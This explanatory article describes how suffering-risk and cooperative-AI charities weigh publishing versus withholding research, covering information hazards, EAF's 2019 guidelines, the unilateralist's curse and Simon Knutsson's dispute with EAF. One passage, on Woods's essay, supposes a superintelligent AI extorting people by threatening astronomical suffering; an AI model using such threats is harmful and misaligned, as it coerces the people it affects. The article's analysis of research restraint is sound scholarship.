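# How suffering-risk and cooperative-AI research groups decide what to publish, share privately or withhold

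## The research groups and their reasons for restraint

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible future events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. A few small charities study how such events might happen and how to make them less likely, and most of their work concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The charities grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. They have shared some drafts only with invited readers and did little to advertise their subject, because they thought a wide readership might do harm.

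The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the London charity with the longest record in the field, defines s-risks in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means relative to expected future suffering, which is calculated by multiplying the suffering in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, counts only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. Farms and slaughterhouses killed about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, but DiGiovanni uses factory farming only as a historical analogy for an s-risk, because no catastrophe large enough to meet the definition has ever happened.

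Researchers sort s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect, as when a civilisation runs very detailed simulations for research and the simulated creatures can suffer. A natural s-risk, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, needs no agent. An agential s-risk is intended, for instance by a sadistic dictator or by an AI system that causes suffering as a tactic in a conflict with another AI system. Agential cases make publication awkward because a person or machine trying to cause such harm could in principle learn something from a good description of it.

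Many of the people involved hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. DiGiovanni explains that in the milder versions, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. In the strictest, no amount of good can make up for a net increase in certain kinds of suffering. A person can care about s-risks without holding any of these views, since nearly every moral view counts extreme suffering as bad. But a careless reader might infer from the strict versions that a universe with nobody in it would be better than one with people and some agony, and might then consider how to act on that conclusion.

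### The groups

CLR credits Brian Tomasik, who published the essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2011, with much of the pioneering thinking on suffering risks. CLR traces its own origins to a Swiss student group of the same period. Under the name Foundational Research Institute (FRI), that group did early, exploratory research on what might cause suffering on a vast scale, and in 2016 it coined the term "risks of astronomical suffering". According to CLR's *Transparency* page, FRI was founded in July 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and spent $28,422 in 2014.

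FRI became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity with much wider interests, such as raising money from professional poker players and campaigning for a larger development-aid budget in Zurich. In 2019 EAF dropped most of this other work to concentrate on s-risks. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which awarded it a two-year, $1 million grant that year.

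CLR took over the s-risk work of both bodies in 2020 and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. EAF ceased operations in 2025. For most of the time since 2020, CLR has studied why AI systems might end up in destructive conflict. A smaller line of work concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the argument that doing what is good by other agents' values makes it more likely that similar agents far away will do the same for yours. The main topics in CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) are malicious "personas" in language models and safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before. CLR's *About us* page lists its funders as individual donors, Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

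Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, according to Sentientism, a website and podcast about ethics. The group does more philosophy and politics than computer science. It develops the arguments for suffering-focused ethics and looks for ways to keep polarisation, totalitarian rule and cruel leaders from shaping the long-term future. It takes donations.

The Cooperative AI Foundation works on cooperative AI, which is research on how AI systems and the people using them can cooperate and avoid destructive conflict. It also funds research, and one of its grants supported experiments at CLR on whether certain kinds of training make AI systems spiteful.

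The groups have people in common. Baumann sat on CLR's board in 2022, as did Jonas Vollmer, who had helped write EAF's rules on communication in 2019. When one group adopted a cautious practice, people in the others knew the reasoning first-hand.

### Harm from true information

The vocabulary for that reasoning comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and then classifies the different kinds. The familiar kind, the data hazard, covers information such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It hardly comes up here because papers on s-risks don't contain blueprints of that sort.

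Other entries in Bostrom's typology fit these groups better. An idea hazard is a general idea that can help someone prepared to use it, even without details. An attention hazard can arise from discussing an idea that anyone could already have looked up. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, and a community that keeps discussing one especially potent way shortens that search. An evocation hazard arises when vivid prose sets off mental states that a dry account of the same facts would not. A signaling hazard is a risk to the author's reputation, because some topics attract cranks and a serious researcher who takes up such a topic may look like one of them. An ideological hazard arises when information combines with what people already believe and produces a harmful result that nobody intended.

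Bostrom did not try to say how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of open discussion. Calling a text an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it. He also warned that clumsy secrecy backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Violence, salience and trust

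The groups have given three separate reasons for restraint, and they have argued for them with very different degrees of care.

Of their reasons for restraint, the groups have said most about the risk of violence. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) described a combination of beliefs that they thought could lead someone to do something terrible. Such a person expects the future to contain more bad than good, thinks they should always maximise expected value by their own judgement, whatever common-sense morality or other people say, and takes their explicit beliefs literally, looking for unconventional ways to act on them. They might try to cause human extinction or obstruct people working to prevent it. EAF already argued against acting alone to maximise expected value, and it regarded taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective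 altruism, so the remaining option was to promote pessimism about the future less.

Someone can accept the argument and keep a suffering-focused ethics, because Vollmer and colleagues thought that an attempt at extinction would very likely fail or backfire and would plausibly leave more suffering behind. The argument's weak point is its evidence. They knew of no specific instance of such aggression, so they had to guess how a very rare reader might behave. I don't think that makes it a bad guess, but it is hard to see what could confirm it other than the disaster itself.

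The worry also only partly fits Bostrom's definition, which covers harm from true information. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. A reader who concluded that it will be dreadful would have misread them, and the harm would come more from that misreading than from anything true in the research.

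CLR gave a different reason in a short 2022 footnote. It leaves much of its research unpublished because it considers raising the salience of s-risks potentially harmful. CLR did not say what the harm would be, and it appears to have published no fuller explanation.

Woods (2025), an outsider, described what the worry might be in *ASI Already Knows About Torture*. Woods reported hearing people say that talk of s-risks could "give an ASI ideas" (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human). Such a system might then try to extort people by threatening astronomical suffering. This reading is plausible because EAF's researchers held in 2019 that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, but CLR has not endorsed it.

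Woods thinks the worry is mistaken. Threats against simulated beings would not move most people, and anyone willing to make them could more easily threaten the target's family or career. A superintelligence will hardly need help to think of threats, since it will have read the whole internet and people have used threats for millennia. Woods also argues that the problem is too hard for a small, closed group to solve alone.

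The objection about superintelligence is strong against an idea hazard. It is weaker against an attention hazard, at least where the adversary is a human or a weaker AI system, because the search that Bostrom described still takes them substantial effort. Without knowing which adversary CLR has in mind, a reader cannot tell how much of the objection applies.

The remaining reason is about the groups' own prospects. Vollmer and colleagues feared that a reputation for dangerous pessimism would exclude them from the most valuable networks and from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also feared it would hinder them in recruiting exceptional people and attracting large donors. They expected careful writing to bring joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to money and talent. This is a signaling hazard in Bostrom's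 sense. Wanting to avoid one is not disreputable, but it gives a group an interest in restraint even when a text would endanger nobody.

The three reasons lead to different decisions about what to publish. A researcher who fears only violence can publish a sober paper on bargaining between AI systems, because it is unlikely to make any reader want to end the world. If the danger is salience, even that paper may be a problem. A group that wants trust and recruits has reason to publish a good deal, since outsiders find it hard to trust or fund research they have never seen.

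### The unilateralist's curse

This leaves open who should decide. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on personal judgment alone, someone will take the step more often than is best, because whoever is most optimistic about it decides for everyone.

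Suppose ten people each have the same harmful text, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty people, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 88%.

In theory, consultation helps a great deal. If each author shows the text to a separate, equally reliable reviewer and publishes only if both think it safe, each pair makes the mistake with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance of publication falls to 1 − 0.99^10, a little under 10%. That result depends heavily on the author's and reviewer's errors being independent. People in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other, and a reviewer who shares the author's blind spot is unlikely to catch the mistake.

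Vetoes can also block harmless, useful texts. If each of the ten had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a text dangerous, a rule that all ten must agree would block it 65% of the time.

Critics have questioned the unilateralist's curse itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* grants that the formal result is correct but points out that it depends on the agents being irrational. A rational agent would notice that nobody else had published, treat that as evidence of danger and require more confidence before publishing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, under which people defer more to the group. These objections count against treating a colleague's unease as decisive, but not against asking for a second opinion.

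The idea has had some influence on the groups. Vollmer and colleagues put an earlier version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), on a reading list about cooperation, and separately encouraged authors to seek feedback before publishing. A commenter on Woods's post cited the curse in suggesting that Woods take the post down until more people had discussed it in private. Woods replied that plenty of private conversations had already taken place and changed nothing.

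### Four practices

Since 2019, the groups have used several main forms of restraint. One is to share drafts privately with chosen researchers and keep them off the open web, which limits both misreading and salience. Another is to write abstractly, discussing mechanisms and remedies and leaving out lurid scenarios. This guards against evocation hazards but does little about salience if the subject itself is the problem. A third is review before publication, the practical answer to the unilateralist's curse. Its value depends on how independent the reviewers are and whether anyone has to act on their advice.

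The fourth is low promotion, which means publishing a text or running a programme without seeking a large audience. CLR wrote in 2022 that its care in communicating about s-risks limited its tools for outreach. It relied instead on individual contact, with more than 150 people that year, and thought perhaps five to ten of them might become really valuable members of its community. It expected the community's growth to stagnate without some kind of mass outreach among effective altruists.

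## The 2019 guidelines on writing about the long-term future

EAF first wrote down its communication guidelines in March 2019, and the surviving private version dates from 10 September that year. Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus wrote the guidelines for people who wanted to reduce suffering in the long-term future. The guidelines were meant to cover all public communication, from social media posts and meetups to books and scholarly papers, and they told authors to follow their spirit rather than their letter. Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for effective altruism, wrote a counterpart for authors whose main concern was human extinction. The two documents were meant to make each side take more care over what worried the other.

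### The argument from three beliefs

EAF's case for restraint concerns people who are pessimistic about the future, willing to act unilaterally in pursuit of the best expected outcome, and literal-minded about their explicit beliefs. Vollmer and colleagues called this combination NNT, after "negative future", "naive consequentialist unilateralism" and "taking ideas seriously".

1. People who combine pessimism, unilateralism and literal-mindedness are much likelier than others to do serious harm, although many of them never will.
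2. Some people will be literal-minded unilateralists whatever EAF does.
3. Writing about s-risks can turn readers into pessimists, either directly or through someone else's garbled retelling.
4. Some of the new pessimists will be literal-minded unilateralists, so the writing enlarges the dangerous group.
5. Authors should therefore promote pessimism less, and go on discouraging unilateralism.

How much this matters depends on step 4. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people read about s-risks, of whom 20% are pessimists, 1% are unilateralists and 30% are literal-minded. If these traits are independent, the dangerous group, those with all three, has 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 6 members. Bleak writing that raised the share of pessimists to 30% would increase the group to nine, and careful writing that lowered it to 10% would reduce the group to three. Halving the share of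 unilateralists would also reduce it to three and would require changing 50 minds instead of 1,000, though those 50 may be the hardest to change.

The beliefs probably aren't independent, so the size of the group is the number of literal-minded unilateralists (30 in this example) multiplied by the share of pessimists among those 30, rather than among all 10,000 readers.

Suppose 24 of the 30 were already pessimists before they read anything about s-risks, perhaps because people drawn to drastic action are also drawn to bleak views. The dangerous group is then four times as large as the simple multiplication suggests, but authors have less influence over it, since even a very bleak essay could add at most six people. Careful writing would not shrink the group if it made only the milder readers more hopeful.

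Dependence can also strengthen EAF's argument. Suppose only six of the 30 start as pessimists, and a bleak essay convinces 5% of readers who aren't already pessimists. At that rate, it adds about one person to the group. But literal-minded people may be unusually easy to persuade with an explicit argument. If the essay convinces half of the remaining 24, it adds twelve.

Authors can also change how often people hold these beliefs together. Essays that discuss bad futures openly and argue just as hard for cooperation might raise pessimism to 30% but leave only 0.25% of pessimists as unilateralists. The group would then have about two members, fewer than the three left by cautious writing that halves pessimism and leaves unilateralism unchanged. EAF recognised something like this, since it took responsibility for ensuring that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writings would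 also share its cooperative approach. The three-belief argument therefore supports teaching cooperation at least as strongly as it supports saying less about how bad the future might be. EAF had no data on which approach works better.

### What EAF asked of authors

The recommendation with the most direct effect on publication was to minimise the chance of readers contemplating extinction. Before publishing, an author should ask whether any reader could conclude that it might be good to cause extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it. Vollmer and colleagues thought a text especially risky if it praised such acts, drew attention to the option of destroying the world or suggested methods. That passage links to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", a paper by the philosopher Simon Knutsson on the world destruction argument, and Bostrom's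 work on information hazards.

EAF encouraged authors to reconsider publishing a text if ideas of this kind were at its core. If readers might only infer such ideas, it asked authors to look for ways to make that less likely. EAF generally preferred articles that covered practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall, and it thought there were already plenty of theoretical articles.

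An author could also send a risky text to researchers as a Google Doc or PDF instead of publishing it online. Vollmer and colleagues thought this kept many of the benefits "without the risks", and reported that EAF had raised awareness of s-risks this way. EAF also shared working papers privately with participants in its 2019 workshops. "Without the risks" is too strong, because people forward files. Still, if the fear is of one very unusual reader, sending a paper to a few dozen known researchers is much less dangerous than posting it publicly, though it also prevents outsiders from checking the argument.

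EAF's advice on presenting opposing views went further than ordinary scholarly practice. EAF said that authors who insisted on discussing fundamental questions should include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. Vollmer and colleagues suggested references, including Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* and an essay by Paul Christiano on why the future might be good. They also advised authors writing about present-day suffering to consider talking about quality of life, or starting from the point that everyone thinks suffering is bad, instead of naming suffering-focused ethics. They thought this framing might be more cooperative and also more convincing, and the second reason is unrelated to preventing violence.

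EAF also asked authors to promote compromise between people with different values, and to acknowledge that preventing extinction and helping civilisation flourish are other ways of improving the long-term future. It asked them to use graphic descriptions of suffering or dystopia only where they were necessary to the main point, and to add context. It feared that vivid passages could prompt rash decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely the outcome was.

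Vollmer and colleagues did not want anyone to lie, so they put honesty first when an author could not reconcile it with cooperation. An author asked to endorse an opposing argument can therefore cite it and still disagree. The rule helps less with omissions. Someone who thinks the future will be terrible but writes only about practical measures has said nothing false, so the rule may never apply, even though readers could misunderstand what the author believes.

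### The checklist and the reviewers

EAF condensed the advice into a checklist. Before writing, an author should consider whether a more practical topic would bring most of the same benefits, and whether a new text would add enough to what already exists to justify its risks. EAF also suggested adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree write something together.

Before publication, the author should consider whether the least sophisticated reader could conclude that the future looks worse than the author thinks, or that raising the risk of extinction might be right. The author should then check that the text treats other views charitably, and consider asking people who hold those views for comments. Vollmer and Gloor also offered to read drafts.

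Nobody had to use this offer or follow the reviewers' advice. It was also limited as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because Vollmer and Gloor had helped write the guidelines. They would be good at spotting departures from the guidelines but less good at spotting mistakes in the guidelines' assumptions about which texts are dangerous. EAF also recommended asking someone with different values, which is a better test of those assumptions. The offer also depended on two people, and Vollmer left the staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in June 2020, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

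EAF also said that people who committed or advocated severe, straightforward violations of common-sense ethics involving violence were not welcome in the community. Beckstead gave examples to show what the rule covers. It applies to robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause, but not to stealing an unattended laptop for the same cause, because that isn't violent, or to lying to a charity's donors. It also doesn't cover an activist who breaks into a factory farm and badly injures a guard while defending herself, because that case is too unclear.

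EAF asked people to tell Vollmer if they knew of anyone advocating or pursuing such violence. It also wanted to hear about anyone who was seriously considering or discussing it, although it did not propose to exclude people for that alone. This measure has an advantage over careful writing because it is aimed at the few people who might act, and works the same way whatever made them pessimists.

### Beckstead's counterpart

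Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* in response to EAF's document and dated his last revision 3 July 2019. The guidelines were mainly for effective altruist organisations that write about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Beckstead listed five organisations as endorsers: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman endorsed them as individuals.

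EAF had also named the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute as organisations Beckstead hoped to encourage. Neither is on his list of endorsers, and neither he nor EAF explained why in the guidelines.

Beckstead asked authors to acknowledge that the long-term future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, for example because AI systems come into conflict or one dominant power follows bad principles. He also asked them not to leave readers thinking that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist. To discourage extremism, he suggested mentioning moral uncertainty, the unilateralist's curse and moral trade (cooperation for mutual benefit between people with different values).

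EAF cared most about the request that authors discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms, so Beckstead put it in bold. He also attached more conditions to it than to anything else. It applied only if the author felt comfortable discussing the topic and thought it plausibly helpful, the audience was likely to be receptive, and the author followed EAF's guidelines.

His clause on truthfulness is more detailed than EAF's. Under it, authors should not treat ideas as more plausible than they believe them to be, discuss hypotheses they find too implausible to merit discussion, cite work that doesn't merit citation or support proposals they find unpromising. He recommended that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism consider asking for feedback from someone who knew the s-risk perspective, and he named Vollmer and Gloor. They were therefore available to check these works for neglect of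 s-risks, as well as to check s-risk texts for danger.

### Whether the bargain was lopsided

When EAF announced the arrangement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had not yet seen the full documents welcomed Beckstead's part of it. Until then, the commenter had thought EAF was compromising on suffering-focused views in exchange for grants. Knutsson (2019) had raised the same suspicion with EAF in November and received no substantive answer.

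The commenter still thought the terms were uneven. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight already has reason to worry about a future full of agony, so that person gives up little by mentioning one. But authors with suffering-focused views had to weaken the case for their own ethics. The commenter asked whether Beckstead had mentioned any specific suffering-focused view, such as negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering.

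EAF replied that both documents encouraged authors to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side, while representing their own views honestly. It also argued that balanced writing would be more persuasive to effective altruists. Its workshops and requests for comments on early drafts had drawn much more engagement than its older writing on suffering-focused ethics, though it was less sure that this held outside the movement. EAF said the arrangement was worth trying and that it would reassess it and end it if necessary.

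The texts mostly support the commenter's claim. Beckstead did ask authors to flag a moral premise that suffering-focused readers reject, which is more than the commenter had assumed. But an author can do that in one clause, and Beckstead did not ask anyone to present the best arguments against the premise. He did not name negative utilitarianism or related views, although he linked to an essay arguing for suffering-focused ethics. He also did not ask authors to consider leaving a text unpublished, whereas EAF asked its own side both to consider that and to present rebuttals.

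In return, EAF expected outside experts to contribute more to its research, and popular effective altruist material to represent s-risks better. The commenter thought the deal might be very good for people who prioritized practical work on s-risks, but bad for those who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics. EAF prioritized the practical work. After feedback from other effective altruists, it had already decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway.

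Other suffering-focused authors had made no such decision. Vollmer and colleagues said they did not presume to speak for these authors, but told them that their behaviour would affect how much the other side reciprocated. An independent philosopher could therefore come under pressure to keep a bargain that someone else negotiated, and might gain little from it.

The commenter suggested two organisations, one for s-risk research and one for suffering-focused ethics. A similar division soon existed. CLR concentrated on AI, while the Center for Reducing Suffering developed the ethical arguments as well.

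After reading the published guidelines, the commenter still saw a difference between the two sides' obligations but allowed that it might be fair. Asked whether an author could argue openly against working on extinction risks, EAF replied briefly that this seemed fine. Asked about advocating voluntary human extinction, EAF said that this might inspire riskier content and that a lot would depend on framing and context. EAF gave no clear rule for that case, but offered to discuss particular drafts privately.

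### Publication and the promised review

Both documents were restricted at first. EAF sent its document to the most active authors and asked them to check with Torges before passing it on. Beckstead shared his with staff at the endorsing organisations and a few other writers. He said it was not intended for publication and asked anyone who wanted to share it more widely to request permission from a colleague at Open Philanthropy.

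Neither gave a safety reason for this, and it is hard to think of a good one. The guidelines contain no frightening scenarios or methods of attack, and they condemn violence at length. Restricting them also worked against their purpose. Authors can't follow advice they haven't seen, and people who had heard of only one half of the bargain naturally thought it was one-sided.

EAF made both texts public in December 2019 after community members asked for more transparency. The guidelines appeared with the charity's plans for 2020, which Vollmer set out in *Effective Altruism Foundation*. EAF listed its handling of the guidelines among the year's mistakes. It thought it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full texts sooner.

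EAF promised to reassess the costs and benefits at the end of 2020. By then the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had taken over the work, and it postponed the evaluation "by a few months", but the delay lasted through 2021. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR reported that it had talked to Open Philanthropy staff and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It admitted that it had given the project fewer resources than it wanted, and planned a more thorough effort for 2022. After revisiting its communication strategy, it might consider broader publicity, such as podcasts and public talks.

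CLR appears never to have published the results of that review, or any decision to renew or end the commitment. It did not mention the guidelines in its annual review for 2022, although it discussed its caution in communicating about s-risks and its decision to leave much of its research unpublished. CLR gave no explanation, but a shortage of money and staff may have been the reason. It had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% after a funding shortfall, and it had lacked the operational capacity to carry out a separate review of all its policies.

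Clifton, who became executive director in August 2023, also did not mention the guidelines in reviewing that year. Nor did the trustees mention them in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), which they signed in October 2024. The trustees listed uncertainty about research directions, losing staff and losing funding as key risks, but not harm from publication. CLR did not mention the guidelines in its review for 2025 or, as of October 2026, on its transparency page.

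CLR has not reported how many authors sent drafts to Vollmer or Gloor, how often a draft changed or stayed private as a result, or whether the organisations that endorsed Beckstead's document wrote more about s-risks afterwards. An evaluation could not have counted any acts of violence the guidelines prevented, but it could have included this information, which would have shown whether each side kept its part of the bargain.

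The commitment was to last until at least the end of 2022, so it may have continued after that. The trustees reported that CLR was still sharing internal research documents with selected outside researchers in 2023, a practice EAF had recommended in 2019.

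## Simon Knutsson's dispute with the Effective Altruism Foundation

Most of what outsiders know about how EAF's guidelines affected other authors comes from its dispute with the Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson. In July 2019, EAF asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. He refused, and in October he published his account of the dispute.

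Knutsson had been a researcher at FRI, EAF's research institute, and had begun the paper there. By 2019 he was a doctoral student at Stockholm University and no longer worked for EAF, but FRI still listed him on its website.

### The paper

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) responded to the most common objection to strict negative utilitarianism, the view that minimising suffering is the only duty. Critics have argued since the 1950s that this view would make it right to kill everyone painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Many of them prefer traditional utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise happiness minus suffering.

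Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection. In his "Suboptimal Earth" case, someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the future will contain 20 units of happiness and 10 of suffering if nobody interferes, and 60 of happiness and 30 of suffering if someone kills and replaces everyone. Traditional utilitarianism favours the replacement because it raises happiness minus suffering from 10 to 30. Negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering triples. If the killer creates no replacements and the future is empty, negative utilitarianism favours the killing because suffering falls from 10 to zero. Traditional utilitarianism forbids it because happiness minus suffering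 also falls from 10 to zero.

Traditional and negative utilitarians can both reply that the killing would not be so objectionable, that it would never be the best option in real life, or that people get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating. Knutsson thought none of these replies helped traditional utilitarians more than negative utilitarians. Even if people usually do better by following ordinary rules, for instance, the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results. He concluded that the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer the traditional theory.

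Knutsson's paper makes a standard kind of philosophical argument, but EAF's worry about it is understandable. To make the implication of negative utilitarianism seem less terrible, Knutsson argued that sentient beings on Earth fare very badly overall, and that killing to prevent worse things is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. He also discussed whether anyone could cause human extinction. The order of the links in EAF's passage on risky content suggests that Vollmer and colleagues saw the paper as an example of writing that draws attention to the option of destroying the world.

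The paper also gives several practical arguments against trying. Human extinction could leave more wild animals to suffer, and another spacefaring civilisation might evolve later. People with unusual values have strong tactical reasons to compromise with everyone else. Knutsson also included an argument, related to the one for ECL, that anyone who decides to kill should expect similar agents elsewhere to do things the killer would hate. These arguments appear in the body of the paper but not in the title or abstract, which were the parts that EAF asked about.

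### From July to November 2019

Knutsson (2019) quoted some of EAF's messages in his essay *Problems in Effective Altruism and Existential Risk and What to Do About Them*. On 18 July, Stefan Torges, EAF's co-executive director, sent him both sets of guidelines and called them a "coordinated effort". Torges acknowledged that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but expected more widely read authors to take its concerns into account. EAF had already given input on key material from 80,000 Hours and on Toby Ord's forthcoming book on existential risk.

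Torges wrote again on 26 July to ask whether Knutsson had considered changing the paper's title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson answered that he probably wouldn't want to, that the paper was already in copy-editing and typesetting, and that he reacted negatively to the question. Torges did not pursue the matter.

The same day, Torges asked if he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his academic position. Torges compared this to "GPI's reservations", referring to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Such reservations may explain why the institute is not on Beckstead's list of endorsers. Knutsson agreed that Torges could say this, provided he presented it as only part of the reason. On 29 July, Knutsson proposed that FRI remove him from its website, and it did.

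Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, dates the $1 million grant to EAF to that same month. The journal *Inquiry* published Knutsson's paper online on 29 August under its original title.

On 6 September, richard_ngo (2019) quoted Suboptimal Earth in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, and asked utilitarians whether they accepted the implication. According to Knutsson, Vollmer told him he had spoken to richard_ngo shortly before the post and might have discouraged it if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

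Knutsson also said, without giving a date, that Torges had contacted a philosophy professor after Knutsson told him about the professor's seminar on pessimism about the future. The seminar's abstract argued that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson didn't know what Torges wrote, and said that a warning about extremists would have been fine, but he feared that EAF would try to silence authors like the professor or get them to edit their work.

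The essay appeared on 16 October. Over the next three weeks Knutsson sent questions to Open Philanthropy and EAF about the grant and Beckstead's role. Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019) summarises two short replies from Torges. On 4 November Torges said he couldn't share further information, and three days later he said EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no reply by the end of the month.

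### Suppression and secrecy

Knutsson mainly complained that EAF was discouraging a legitimate philosophical view. He objected to its advice against promoting pessimism, and pointed out that most of the opposing works it suggested citing were by Beckstead and his colleagues. He believed that scholarship depends on open debate between such ideas.

Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive. Beckstead, Ord, Bostrom and MacAskill had promoted moral views that might justify killing in replacement cases, so he did not find it credible that they worried so much about talk of ethics leading to murder. He suspected that they worried specifically about killing that would prevent a vast and happy future, and that Beckstead may have seen the grant as a chance to weaken a rival to his own ethics. He did not accuse EAF's staff of malice, and he thought Torges was trying to help those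 who suffer.

Knutsson was right that EAF had other motives, such as attracting donors and talent, but it had stated them in the guidelines. The suspicion about protecting Beckstead's ethics fits less well with the forum post. Vollmer apparently accepted the replacement framing, which embarrasses traditional utilitarians, and might have discouraged the world destruction framing, which is mainly a problem for negative utilitarians. Someone trying to protect traditional utilitarianism from criticism would have had more reason to object to the post that appeared.

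That post started an open argument. Carl Shulman, who had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, rejected the thought experiments and said he was not a utilitarian. He argued that it would be sensible to keep people willing to commit such atrocities away from power, and that this applied even more strongly to negative utilitarians. Knutsson disputed this in the same thread.

Philosophers have also kept discussing the objection in journals. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revised negative utilitarianism to avoid the implication that people must end all sentient life. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, a reply, raises the possibility that negative utilitarians should stop advocating their theory because knowing that some people seriously hold it could make others suffer. This reason for restraint doesn't depend on violence or EAF's reputation.

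So EAF clearly did not suppress the view in academic philosophy. It is much harder to tell whether EAF discouraged people who depended more on effective altruist money, because an author who read the guidelines and dropped an essay would have left no public trace.

Knutsson had the stronger case on secrecy. He pointed out that EAF claimed to strive for "full transparency" and that Open Philanthropy called openness a core value, yet both had kept the guidelines private and would not answer his questions. He also recalled, though he wasn't sure of the details, that Lukas Gloor and William MacAskill had once discussed a compromise under which effective altruists would treat suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. He didn't know whether they had agreed on anything, but thought that nobody should settle such matters in private. Two months after his essay, EAF conceded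 that it had kept the guidelines private for too long.

Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were unimpressed by the essay. One commenter called it petty and found it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. The commenter also faulted Knutsson for hardly checking his claims and for giving the people he criticised no right of reply. Another thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable. Knutsson made this criticism easier by also complaining about reading lists, a philosopher's CV and ghostwriting, and he had to correct one of his statements about ghostwriting.

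Knutsson said he did not ask for comment first because he did not expect honest answers from many of the people concerned, lacked the time, and was afraid. He worried that someone who placed enormous value on the far future might use violence to silence a pessimist. EAF's concern was that a pessimist might try to end the world. In 2018, Knutsson had shown a substantially different draft to some of the people he criticised, including the people who later wrote EAF's guidelines.

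The readers' complaint about fairness is therefore justified for the essay as first published. It is weaker for the grant dispute, because Knutsson asked EAF and Open Philanthropy specific questions within weeks and would have published their answers if they had let him.

### The grant and its conditions

The grant was large for EAF. Spread evenly over two years, it came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Without it, EAF could have covered 15 months of spending from its reserves of about $1.3 million.

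Open Philanthropy named Beckstead and Claire Zabel as the staff who investigated the grant. It wrote on the grant page that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. For this reason it had been ambivalent about EAF's work, though it liked some of the projects. It said a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF, and other grantees in the field, to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. EAF's staff reviewed the page before publication.

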